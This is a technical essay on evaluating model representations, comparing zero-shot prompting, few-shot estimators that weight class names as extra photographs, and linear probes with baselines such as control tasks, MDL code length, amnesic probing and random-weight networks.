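Bensaid and colleagues propose a simple model to explain why a class name might be worth a certain number of photographs. They assume that each class has a true mean m in feature space. The vectors of its photographs scatter around m with variance s², and the text vector T of its name deviates from m with variance t². Both errors are Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction.

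Given n photographs with average x̄, the most probable m is the one that minimises

n‖m − x̄‖²/(2s²) + ‖m − T‖²/(2t²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives n(m − x̄)/s² + (m − T)/t² = 0. Multiplying by s² and writing k = s²/t² turns this into n(m − x̄) + k(m − T) = 0, so

m = (n·x̄ + k·T)/(n + k).

The class name therefore has the same effect as k extra photographs whose average is T. It is worth more when photographs of the class vary a lot (large s²) and less when T is far from the class mean (large t²).

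Take k = 4, and suppose that for one feature the photographs average 2 and the text vector has the value 1:

| Photographs per class | Weight of the photographs | Weight of the name | Estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 20% | 1.8 |

The classifier assigns a new photograph to the class with the nearest estimated mean. With n = 0, this is zero-shot classification. When n is much larger than k, the name has little effect, and the result is a linear classifier trained on photographs alone. Zero-shot evaluation and probing are therefore extreme cases of the same estimator, and few-shot methods that use both names and photographs lie between them.

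In this model, the name alone has an error of t² in each direction, and the average of n photographs has an error of s²/n. The two should therefore tie when n = s²/t² = k. Zero-shot CLIP ties with a four-shot probe, which suggests that k is about 4.

### Measured values

Bensaid and colleagues measured k as the value that gave the best accuracy on validation data. It was 4 for CLIP and two versions of SigLIP, another CLIP-style model, and 8 for MetaCLIP and PE-Core. They also tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, with a small text head that other researchers later trained on 12 million captions. For this model k was 1, and the names alone scored more than 20 points below photographs alone. All these values are powers of two, which suggests a coarse search, so the difference between 4 and 8 may not mean much.

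For their main results they used logistic regression instead of the nearest mean. They added the class names as weighted training examples and penalised differences between the learned weights and the zero-shot classifier's weights. CLIP's developers had tried a similar penalty, but their tuning often made it so strong that the photographs had no effect. The table shows average accuracy on 11 datasets. The CLIP scores without class names come from earlier work that used a plain probe.

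| Encoder | Class names used | No photographs | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | – | 45.8% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| CLIP | Yes | 65.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% | 81.4% |
| DINOv3 | No | – | 62.0% | 78.9% | 86.2% |
| PE-Core-L | Yes | 83.8% | 87.1% | 89.4% | 91.4% |

With the names included, the first photograph raises accuracy instead of lowering it. For CLIP, the gap between using and not using the names shrinks from 25.3 points with one shot to 2.6 with 16, though better tuning may account for some of it. PE-Core-L is larger than DINOv3, so a fairer comparison uses a PE-Core the same size as DINOv3, which leads it by 20.7 points with one shot but by only 1.8 with 16. Scores therefore depend mostly on whether an encoder comes with good class names when there are very few photographs, and on the quality of its image features when there are many.

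The weight given to the name matters more than how the classifier uses it. Using names only as training examples or only as a penalty gave similar results once the strength was well chosen. Lin and colleagues' method gives the names and the photographs equal total weight, so with one shot the name counts only as much as one photograph. On PE-Core-L's features, the method scored 81.0% with one shot, lower than with no photographs. With 16 shots it scored 90.7%, close to the best result.

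### Are the errors really Gaussian?

The formula assumes that both errors are equally large in every direction, and there is good evidence that they aren't. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied 512 features of a CLIP model for photographs and their captions. The photograph vectors and the caption vectors each formed a stretched, tilted shell, with some features varying much more than others. The shells were in different places, and two features were enough to tell every photograph from every caption. Bensaid and colleagues remove this shift by centring each set on its own mean, but that doesn't make the shells round. The evidence is indirect, because the shells contain photographs of all kinds and the formula concerns the scatter within one class.

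More direct evidence comes from Bensaid and colleagues, who calculated k for CLIP from the measured variances and got values that were too low. Averaged over 2 to 16 shots, accuracy was 67.9% with photographs alone, 70.9% with the calculated k and 73.8% with the best k. They attribute the low values to the text vectors differing from the class means mainly in a few directions. Suppose there are 100 features, all with an s² of 1, and the name's squared error is 0.1 for 99 of them and 90.1 for the last. The average squared error is 1, so the calculated k is 1, even though the name is worth 10 photographs for 99 of the features.

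If the scatter has a different shape for photographs and names, no single k is right. With covariance matrices S for the photographs and R for the name, the estimate becomes

m = (nS⁻¹ + R⁻¹)⁻¹(nS⁻¹x̄ + R⁻¹T),

which gives the name a different weight in each direction. It reduces to the simple formula only if R = S/k, meaning that the two errors have the same shape and differ only in size.

Assuming round scatter also lowers accuracy. On PE-Core-L's features with 16 shots, choosing the nearest estimated mean gave 88.7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which allows stretched scatter but assumes the same shape for every class, gave 91.3%, almost as high as the full method. With one shot the two differed little, probably because so few photographs reveal little about the shape. A stretched Gaussian may therefore describe the photographs reasonably well, though a round one does not.

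An encoder's k is also an average over tasks. CLIP's k of 4 is a poor guide to datasets where the class names are worth less than one labelled photograph, or where they are worth 184.

### Descriptions that may be wrong

In the model of Bensaid and colleagues, a class name can represent its class imprecisely but can't refer to something else, as "crane" does when the text encoder encodes it as the machine instead of the bird. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) analyses this possibility for language models. It uses the same formula for combining a description with solved examples, but adds a probability p that the description is about the right task.

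In one of their calculations, the task is to learn five unknown numbers from noisy examples. A precise description is worth about 106 examples if it is certain to be about the right task. If there is a 10% chance that it isn't, it is worth only 4.7 examples, and making it more precise barely helps. Without examples to check the description against, the best predictor has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Its error is then at least 1 − p² of the error with no information, where p is the probability that the description is about the right task. Here that is 19%. When 100 examples are already available to help show whether the description applies, adding it is worth another 83.5 examples.

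Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether real models use descriptions this well. Their prompts listed numbers drawn around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next number. A description gave the mean to within a standard deviation of 10, so k was 60²/10² = 36. By their measure, an ideal predictor gained the equivalent of 34.6 examples from the description. Without written reasoning, none of the five models they could test this way gained a third of that. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal.

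When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, the ideal gain fell to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 reached this gain when they reasoned before answering, but gained only about one example when they did not. The same prompt can therefore be worth very different numbers of examples to the same model. These prompts stated the precision and the chance of error as numbers, but a model usually has to judge both from the wording of an instruction.

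## What does each method give the representation credit for?

A good score depends on several things, and the tests differ in which of them the model has to get right by itself. A probe, for example, learns from labelled photographs much of what a prompted model has to supply without them.

### Six requirements

Suppose a vision-language model sees a photograph of a purple finch and has to name the species. Six things have to go right:

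- The information is present in the features. If the encoder has blurred away the pattern on the bird's sides, no later step can recover it.
- A linear rule can reach the information. In the earlier example with two numbers that are equal for one species and different for the other, it can't.
- The direction in which the information lies matches the words. Male purple finches are closer to raspberry red than to purple, so a text encoder that knows the colour better than the bird could put "purple finch" in the wrong place.
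- The model understands the request. It might describe the bird feeder instead of naming the bird.
- The model carries out the computation. To say how many purple finches are at the feeder, for instance, it has to count them as well as recognise them.
- The answer has the expected form. The model might write "Haemorhous purpureus", which is the correct scientific name, and an exact-match program would mark it wrong.

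The table shows which of these each test requires.

| Requirement | Linear probe | Fine-tuning | Zero-shot with a CLIP-style model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Required | Only in the input, since training can bring it into the features | Required | Required |
| A linear rule can reach it | Required | Labels can supply this | Required | Required in the final hidden state |
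| Direction matches the words | Labels supply the direction | Labels supply the direction | Required | Required for the answer words |
| Request is understood | Labels define the task | Labels define the task | Only the class names | Required, though solved examples help |
| Computation is carried out | Only a weighted sum, which the probe adds | Labels can supply this | Only a comparison of vectors, which the evaluator makes | Required |
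| Answer has the expected form | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Required in free generation |

A language model needs information to be in a linear form only in the final hidden state, which the unembedding reads. Later layers can convert information that an earlier layer holds in a non-linear form, so a prompt can succeed where a linear probe on the earlier layer fails. Solved examples in a prompt also provide labels, but the model has to infer a rule from them itself, whereas a training algorithm fits the probe's rule.

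Small weaknesses add up when a test has many requirements. Suppose each of the six holds for 95% of photographs, independently of the others. A probe that needs only the first two would be right on 0.95², or about 90%, of the photographs. A freely generated answer, which needs all six, would be right on 0.95⁶, or about 74%, if we ignore lucky guesses. The gap would come from the four extra requirements, each of which fails only 5% of the time. A high score in free generation is strong evidence that all six requirements hold, but a low score shows only that at least one of them often fails.

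### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) mathematically defines how much information an observer with limited computing power can extract. Its opening example is a set of intercepted encrypted messages, which contain full information about the sender's plans but are useless to anyone without the computing power to decrypt them.

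Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. For features Z and a label Y, the observer's remaining uncertainty is

H_V(Y | Z) = inf_(f in V) E[ −log₂ f(Y | Z) ],

where f(Y | Z) is the probability that rule f gives to the correct label, and "inf" means the lowest average loss that the rules in V can reach or approach. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who doesn't see the features. The usable information, in bits, is the difference:

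I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only the rules a linear probe can express, V-information measures what a linear probe could extract with unlimited labels.

In the finch example, each bird is described by two numbers, each +1 or −1, and equal numbers mean a purple finch. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. An unrestricted observer can always name the species, so the features contain one bit of information about it. The best a linear probe can do is give each species a probability of 50%, so its loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. H_V(Y) is also 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe on the product can bring the loss as close to 0 as we like, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

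Under Xu and colleagues' definition, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. They consider this a strength because the purpose of learning features is to let simple rules make good predictions.

A probe's average loss on test photographs gives an estimate of usable information. If the two finches are equally common and the probe's loss averages 0.3 bits, the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits. The true value may be higher, because a probe trained on limited data may not have found the best rule. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. For many simple sets of rules, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled photographs, so four times as many photographs would halve it.

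The amount of usable information depends on the observer as well as the features, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also points out. We therefore can't say how much a model's features reveal about finches without specifying what kind of rule we will use to read them.

The definition also shows that a small gap between probe and prompt is normal and is not evidence of a hidden ability. A language model's "Yes" or "No" answer comes from applying one fixed linear rule to its final hidden state. A probe trained on the same hidden state can learn any linear rule, including that one. Adding rules to V cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, so with enough labels the probe's loss will be no higher than the prompted answer's, and usually lower.

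### Dividing the gap with a probe

Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *TART*, used a probe to divide the gap between fine-tuning and in-context evaluation into two parts. If A stands for accuracy, then

A_fine-tuned − A_in-context = (A_fine-tuned − A_probe) + (A_probe − A_in-context).

They attribute the first difference to insufficient representations and the second to insufficient reasoning. The equation always holds because A_probe cancels out, so any dispute is about what the two differences mean.

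Here is an example with invented scores:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88% |
| Linear probe | 82% |
| In-context | 64% |

The total gap is 24 points. The representation part is 88 − 82 = 6 points, and the reasoning part is 82 − 64 = 18 points, or 75% of the total.

Bhatia and colleagues tested small models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and Bloom families on six two-class tasks, such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. The reasoning part accounted for up to 79% of the gap. The largest of these models had 560 million weights, less than a three-hundredth of GPT-3's, so we can't assume the figure holds for current models.

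They also measured how fine-tuning changes the features, by training one probe on the original model and another on the fine-tuned one. The second probe did better, but this improvement explained only about 27% of what fine-tuning gained over in-context evaluation. Most of the gain came from making better use of the features.

A separate transformer with 22 million weights narrowed the gap between in-context evaluation and full fine-tuning without being trained on each task. It was trained to do the reasoning part using only artificial logistic regression problems. It then received the language model's vectors for some labelled texts, compressed to 16 numbers each, and classified new texts. On 14 tasks, this module scored on average 18.4 points higher than in-context evaluation and came within 3.1 points of full fine-tuning. The same module worked for all three model families without further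 training.

Like the probe scores, this is good evidence that the features contained usable information about the tasks. It doesn't show why the language models failed to use that information, because the module took over every step after the features were computed: finding a rule, setting the threshold and choosing a class.

"Reasoning" is therefore too narrow a name for the second part, which also includes calibration and format errors. In the invented example, suppose that moving the threshold between the two answers raises in-context accuracy from 64% to 76%. Then the badly placed threshold accounts for 12 of the 18 "reasoning" points, and everything else accounts for only 6. Such cases are realistic, since Zhao and colleagues and Villuri and colleagues found misplaced thresholds in prompted models.

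The representation part is also a mixture, because fine-tuning can learn new features from the labels, which makes this part larger, and can damage features that were already good. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images, fine-tuning scored 7 points lower than the probe. The representation part would then be −7 points, and the reasoning part would be more than 100% of any gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

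### Adding words to frozen features

A probe's score depends only on the image features, while a zero-shot score also depends on the text vectors. If the image encoder stays frozen, an evaluator can change the zero-shot score by changing the text vectors, without affecting the probe's score.

*LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) froze pretrained image encoders and trained text encoders to match them, using the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP. Two of the image encoders, DINO and MoCo v3, had learned from photographs without labels or captions. With text encoders trained on 15 million captioned images, these two scored 55.5% and 55.4% zero-shot on ImageNet, a little over 20 points below their probe scores.

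Captions serve the same purpose in this method as labels do in a probe. The system uses them to learn which directions in the image features correspond to which words. Zhai and colleagues describe this as teaching a text model to read out good representations. Unlike a probe's labels, captions cover many subjects at once, so nobody has to collect labels for each new task.

A zero-shot score also depends on what the image encoder was trained for, even when a text encoder is added. A third encoder of the same design, trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 64.3% zero-shot on ImageNet, about 9 points more than DINO. But it found the right caption for a photograph only 25.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for DINO. Its ImageNet score was high partly because it had already learned to separate the classes in the test.

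When Zhai and colleagues trained on their own dataset of 4 billion captioned images, letting the image encoder adapt to the captions lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 70.1% to 57.2%, though they had thought it might help. The adapted encoder matched the training captions better, but a few-shot probe on its features did worse. They suggest that web captions are good for learning what words refer to but too imprecise to improve image features that are already strong.

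*DINOv2 Meets Text* (Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to DINOv2. With the image encoder frozen, the model reached 78.8% on ImageNet, compared with 73.0% for a CLIP model of the same size trained from scratch on the same data. The paper's full method, dino.txt, reached 81.4%, but it adds two trainable layers on top of the image encoder, so this score doesn't measure the original features alone. The extra layers themselves made almost no difference to ImageNet accuracy. They mainly helped with finding the right photograph for a caption, raising accuracy from 35.1% to 42.1%.

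DINOv3 now has a text encoder of this kind too, and *dinov3.seg* (2026) uses it to label image regions from class names. DINOv3 couldn't be tested zero-shot before because it had no text encoder, even though its representation already contained information about the classes.

In *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024) froze both an ordinary language model and the image model DINOv2. They trained only a small network to map the language model's text vectors into the space of DINOv2's image vectors. With 563,000 captioned images and less than an hour of training on one GPU, this method reached 51% accuracy on ImageNet.

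They also measured how much of a zero-shot score comes from the text. They kept the image features the same, changed the language model, and tested the system on classes it had not seen when learning the mapping. Averaged over four datasets, accuracy was 14.2% when BERT-Large encoded the class names and 42.8% when Gemma 2 did. When they replaced the names with arbitrary codes, accuracy fell to 4.5%, close to guessing. Someone judging DINOv2's features by these scores could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the language model used.

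### Why some features are easier to match with words

The image features still matter. When Jose and colleagues trained a text encoder for a frozen MAE, it scored only 52.3% on ImageNet, 26.5 points less than DINOv2. Probing would suggest a much smaller gap, since MAE's features reach 75.8% with a large encoder and plenty of labels.

In *Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Agrawal (2024) looked for a property that predicts how well image features match text. They froze a language model and a range of image encoders, and trained only a linear connection between them on 2.2 million captioned images. Then they measured how often the right caption or photograph was among the top ten matches. Across the image encoders, this score correlated at 0.991 with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet, but only at 0.847 with linear probe accuracy.

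A likely reason is that a probe can put large weights on a few useful features and ignore the rest. Photographs of purple finches could be scattered widely in feature space and still lie on one side of a flat boundary. Nearest-neighbour classification works well only if photographs of the same species are close together. Matching with text has a similar requirement, because a single text vector has to be close to all of them. The evidence comes from only a few encoder families, so the exact difference between the correlations is uncertain.

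### Training that changes one score and not the other

A change to the image features that loses no information can still ruin a zero-shot score. In the earlier example with three features, the photograph's vector was (2/7, 3/7, 6/7), and its cosine was 20/21 with "purple finch" and 19/21 with "house finch". Suppose further training swaps the first two features of every photograph. A new probe would swap the corresponding weights and do exactly as well as before. But if the text encoder stays the same, the photograph's new vector, (3/7, 2/7, 6/7), has a cosine of 19/21 with "purple finch" and 20/21 with "house finch", so the zero-shot classifier gets the species wrong.

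Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*. They further trained the image encoder of a finished CLIP model while keeping its text encoder frozen. In one version, they trained it only to reproduce DINOv2's similarities between photographs. Average zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.8% to 56.6%, while average probe accuracy hardly changed, from 44.7% to 44.4%. The features were about as useful to a linear classifier as before, but they matched the text vectors less well.

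The paper's main method, ComCLIP, combines this goal with CLIP's contrastive loss and a penalty for moving the image vectors too far. Applied to a SigLIP model, it raised average zero-shot accuracy from 71.24% to 72.15% and left average probe accuracy unchanged at 70.9%. These results come from a single training run. Because the image encoder changed, gains in probe accuracy on some datasets could have offset losses on others.

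A comparison by Wang and colleagues is more convincing because they repeated it with three random seeds. CLIP-Refine, an earlier method, raised the original CLIP's zero-shot average from 61.8% to 62.9% but lowered its probe average from 44.7% to 42.3%. ComCLIP reached almost the same zero-shot average, 63.0%, with a probe average of 49.0%. Zero-shot accuracy alone would not show the gap of almost 7 points between the two refined models' probe averages.

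Part of that difference comes from the training data, because each method used the captions that suited it best. When both used the same captions, ComCLIP's lead on the probe was 4.1 points. The zero-shot and probe scores are also harder to compare because they cover different datasets. The zero-shot average covers 12, including pets, textures and satellite images, while the probe average covers only five, two of which involve counting objects or judging distance in computer-generated scenes.

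Better training can also raise both zero-shot classification and linear probing scores. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) trained small CLIP models from scratch and made the matching task harder by adding artificial wrong answers built from the vectors of other captions and images. Both scores improved, though in one set-up the zero-shot score on ImageNet rose only from 10.4% to 11.0%.

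### Should features count if nobody can ask for them?

There is a good case for counting only what a model can do when asked. Someone who uses a model through text never sees its features and can't use information that only a trained probe can extract. A probe also learns the task during the test, so it can't show which tasks the model learned in pretraining, which is what Radford and colleagues wanted zero-shot tests to measure.

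The opposing argument is that a text interface is a separate component, which someone else can add later. Adding a text encoder to DINO left its features unchanged, so it would be odd to say they had improved. Many uses of an image encoder also involve no class names. For those uses, an encoder would score lower on a zero-shot test because it lacks something its users don't need.

*LeVLJEPA* shows that the best zero-shot classifier needn't supply the best features. Its encoder scored 42.5% zero-shot on ImageNet, compared with 50.8% for a SigLIP model trained on the same data, although their probe scores were within a point of each other. When the researchers connected each frozen encoder to a small language model to answer questions about images, the order reversed. On one set of questions, the language model answered 54.1% correctly with LeVLJEPA's encoder and 47.7% with SigLIP's. This is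 weak evidence of a general trade-off, because the study compared only three encoders and the question-answering test, unlike the other two, used the vectors of all the image patches.

A probe gives higher scores to features that a linear rule can use, just as a zero-shot test gives higher scores to features that match words, so neither is a neutral measure of what features are worth. Crediting a representation only for the information it contains would mean allowing every possible rule, and by that standard the raw pixels are at least as good as any features computed from them.

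The two views conflict most clearly when training improves a model's use of words but makes its features less useful to a linear classifier. For example, applying CLIP-Refine to the original CLIP raised accuracy from 57.1% to about 64.5% on a standard test of finding the right photograph for a caption, but lowered the probe average by 2.4 points. The refined model is the better choice for searching a photo collection by typing descriptions, but someone who plans to train linear classifiers for traffic signs or house numbers, both of which are in the probe average, has reason to prefer the original.

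## When does a probe score describe the model and when the probe?

A probe score describes the model only if the same probe does clearly worse on features from an untrained network. A high score alone isn't enough, because the probe trains on labels and may learn the task from features that almost any network would supply. It may also rely on a surface cue, such as a bird feeder that appears in most of the purple finch photographs, or find information in the features that the model doesn't use to produce its own answers.

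### Training a probe on random labels

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trains probes on random labels. In the real task, the probe predicts a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags such as "singular noun". In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "finch" might always count as a preposition. A language model can't have learned these tags in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

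These are their results for features from the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large non-linear one adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the extra flexibility mostly helps the probe memorise. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes, didn't reliably help.

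Accuracy also differed little between trained and untrained features. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a network with random weights that took ELMo's word vectors as input. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word is usually right. Selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo's second layer and 20.6 for the random network, which suggests that the probe on the random network relied more on recognising individual words.

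*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because its control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one tag, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt. The probe got 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison by that measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether the control score reflects the probe alone. Features that make each word easy to identify also make its random tag easy to memorise.

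Control tasks are also harder to design for whole sentences because there is no fixed list of sentences to assign tags to (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). One solution is to build the control around the cue the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning work when inserted into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

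### Counting bits instead of errors

Memorising random tags takes many examples, which final accuracy doesn't reveal. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Imagine that two people have the same feature vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help from the features. Both people then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K classes and batches ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

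L = t₁·log₂ K − Σ_i Σ_j log₂ p_i(y_j | z_j),

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels and j runs over the next batch, from t_i + 1 to t_(i+1).

Suppose there are 100 finches, half from each of two species. The first 10 labels take 1 bit each to encode. If a probe trained on those 10 has an average loss of 0.5 bits on the next 30 birds, their labels take 15 bits. If a probe trained on the first 40 has an average loss of 0.2 bits on the last 60, their labels take 12 bits. The total is 37 bits, compared with 100 without the features. If the features were harder to learn from, the first probe's loss might be 0.9 bits and the second's still 0.2. The total would then be 49 bits, even though the second probe is just as good.

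Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the codes were 96 and 515 kilobits long. On the word vectors that ELMo starts from, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), while their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). A second way of computing code length, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave similar results.

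The method also separated trained from untrained networks. In another part-of-speech test, a trained layer of ELMo scored 97.8% and a random one 95.7%, but the trained layer needed only 192 kilobits, compared with 294 for the random one. Belinkov notes that the result still depends on the type of probe and the dataset. A short code shows that the features have a regular relationship to the labels, but the model might never use that relationship.

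### Removing the information

The model and the probe are trained separately, so a probe can only show that a property is correlated with the features. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still predict it from the models' features.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by deleting the information and watching what the model does. They train a linear probe with weights w and remove its direction from every feature vector h:

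h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)·w.

If a probe has weights w = (1, 1) and the model's representation is h = (3, 1), then w·h = 4 and ‖w‖² = 2, so removing the probe's direction from h gives h′ = (3, 1) − 2·(1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's score on h′ is 0, as it would be for any h. Other directions may still carry some of the information, so the procedure trains a new probe on the resulting vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. The model then makes its predictions from what is left.

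They did this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted about 94% of words correctly beforehand. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common class | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
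| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase quite well, but removing that information did not worsen BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in prediction accuracy (0.085), though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

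The result for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing them meant deleting 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and deleting that many at random did nearly as much damage. The result for phrases is also limited, because the word BERT was predicting was visible in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. They suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have used the information, which deleting it from the last layer wouldn't reveal.

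### A probe on a network with random weights

A time-series study shows how much one baseline can change the meaning of a probe-prompt gap, the margin by which a probe on a model's hidden states outperforms the model's own answers. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models recordings from six datasets. The tasks included telling a desktop computer from a laptop by its electricity use, detecting whale calls in underwater sound and recognising types of lightning. Each prompt contained the recording as a list of digits, an image (usually a line plot), or both, followed by a multiple-choice question. They scored the model's written answer, then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of the same prompt.

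Their measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. For each class, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of correct answers among those naming the class, and recall R is the share of the class's recordings that the model correctly identifies.

With digits and images together, the prompted models scored between 0.150 and 0.261, below the 0.296 from guessing uniformly at random. The probes scored between 0.611 and 0.672. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models represent much more about time series than their answers show.

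They also probed a copy of Llama 3.2, one of the three models, with random weights in place of the trained ones. It had never seen a time series or anything else, and it scored 0.583. For Llama, the only model with a matching random copy, the gap then splits into two parts:

0.611 − 0.150 = (0.611 − 0.583) + (0.583 − 0.150) = 0.028 + 0.433.

Only the first part, 6% of the gap, is an improvement over a network without pretraining. The rest is not evidence of a hidden ability, because an untrained network reaches the same score once a probe has learned the classes from labels. It can do so because random weights scramble the digits but preserve some of the differences between recordings. The other two models' probes score 0.066 and 0.089 higher than the random network's, but these models have different designs and sizes, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

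Llama's trained features did better than random ones on five of the six datasets, but much worse on lightning (0.223 against 0.436), which had just 70 training recordings. Without lightning, their average margin over random features grows from 0.028 to 0.075. The muscle dataset had only 47 test recordings, so a difference of a few recordings can noticeably change its score.

Schumacher and colleagues reply that the margin is much larger when the input includes only images:

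| Input | Llama, prompted | Llama, probed | Random weights, probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.132 | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| Images | 0.132 | 0.678 | 0.172 |
| Both | 0.150 | 0.611 | 0.583 |

(Some of their averages differ slightly from the individual scores behind them, but not by enough to reverse these comparisons.)

The reply is partly convincing for images. A score of 0.678 is well above guessing, and the probe must have got the information through the trained network. But on each dataset, the random network scored exactly what always guessing the same class would score. Its final hidden state apparently carried no usable information about the image, so it is an easy baseline to beat. A probe on the raw pixels, or on an image encoder with random weights, would be a harder one. On digits, the trained features scored lower than the random ones, so that result gives no evidence that pretraining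 helped.

Pretraining may still have taught Llama something about digits despite that tie. ELMo's second layer also tied with a random network on accuracy, and only selectivity separated them. A similar test might separate trained from random features here. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one random network and that their probes may rely on simple cues, such as the range of the values or a steady trend.

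A prompted score below random guessing can also mean that the model is giving the same answer every time. With two equally common classes, such a model scores 2/3 on one class and 0 on the other, for a macro F1 of 0.333, while random guessing gets about 0.5. Llama scored exactly 0.333 on the computer images. Moving the threshold, as Zhao and colleagues did for GPT-3, might have raised such scores, but Schumacher and colleagues don't report trying it. They did try ten rewordings of the prompt, with an average gap of 0.088 between the best and worst scores, and two solved examples per class, which slightly lowered the average score for all three models. The probes also had far more information about the task, because they learned from between 70 and 34,779 labelled recordings.

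### What do hidden states add to cheaper evidence?

Many recent probes predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, but this is partly predictable from the question alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts, and 19.5% of those about events after its training data ended. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting that a question mentions a recent year.

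Kazei compares each probe with the best of four classifiers that never see the hidden states. These classifiers use features such as the question's words and length, and in one case a human's estimate of its difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's advantage across all questions was 2.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between test splits. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the advantage was 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. It was only 5.8 points for a Qwen model larger than the Llama model, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suspects the cause is differences in training after pretraining. A finding about one model's hidden states may not hold for another's, even on the same questions.

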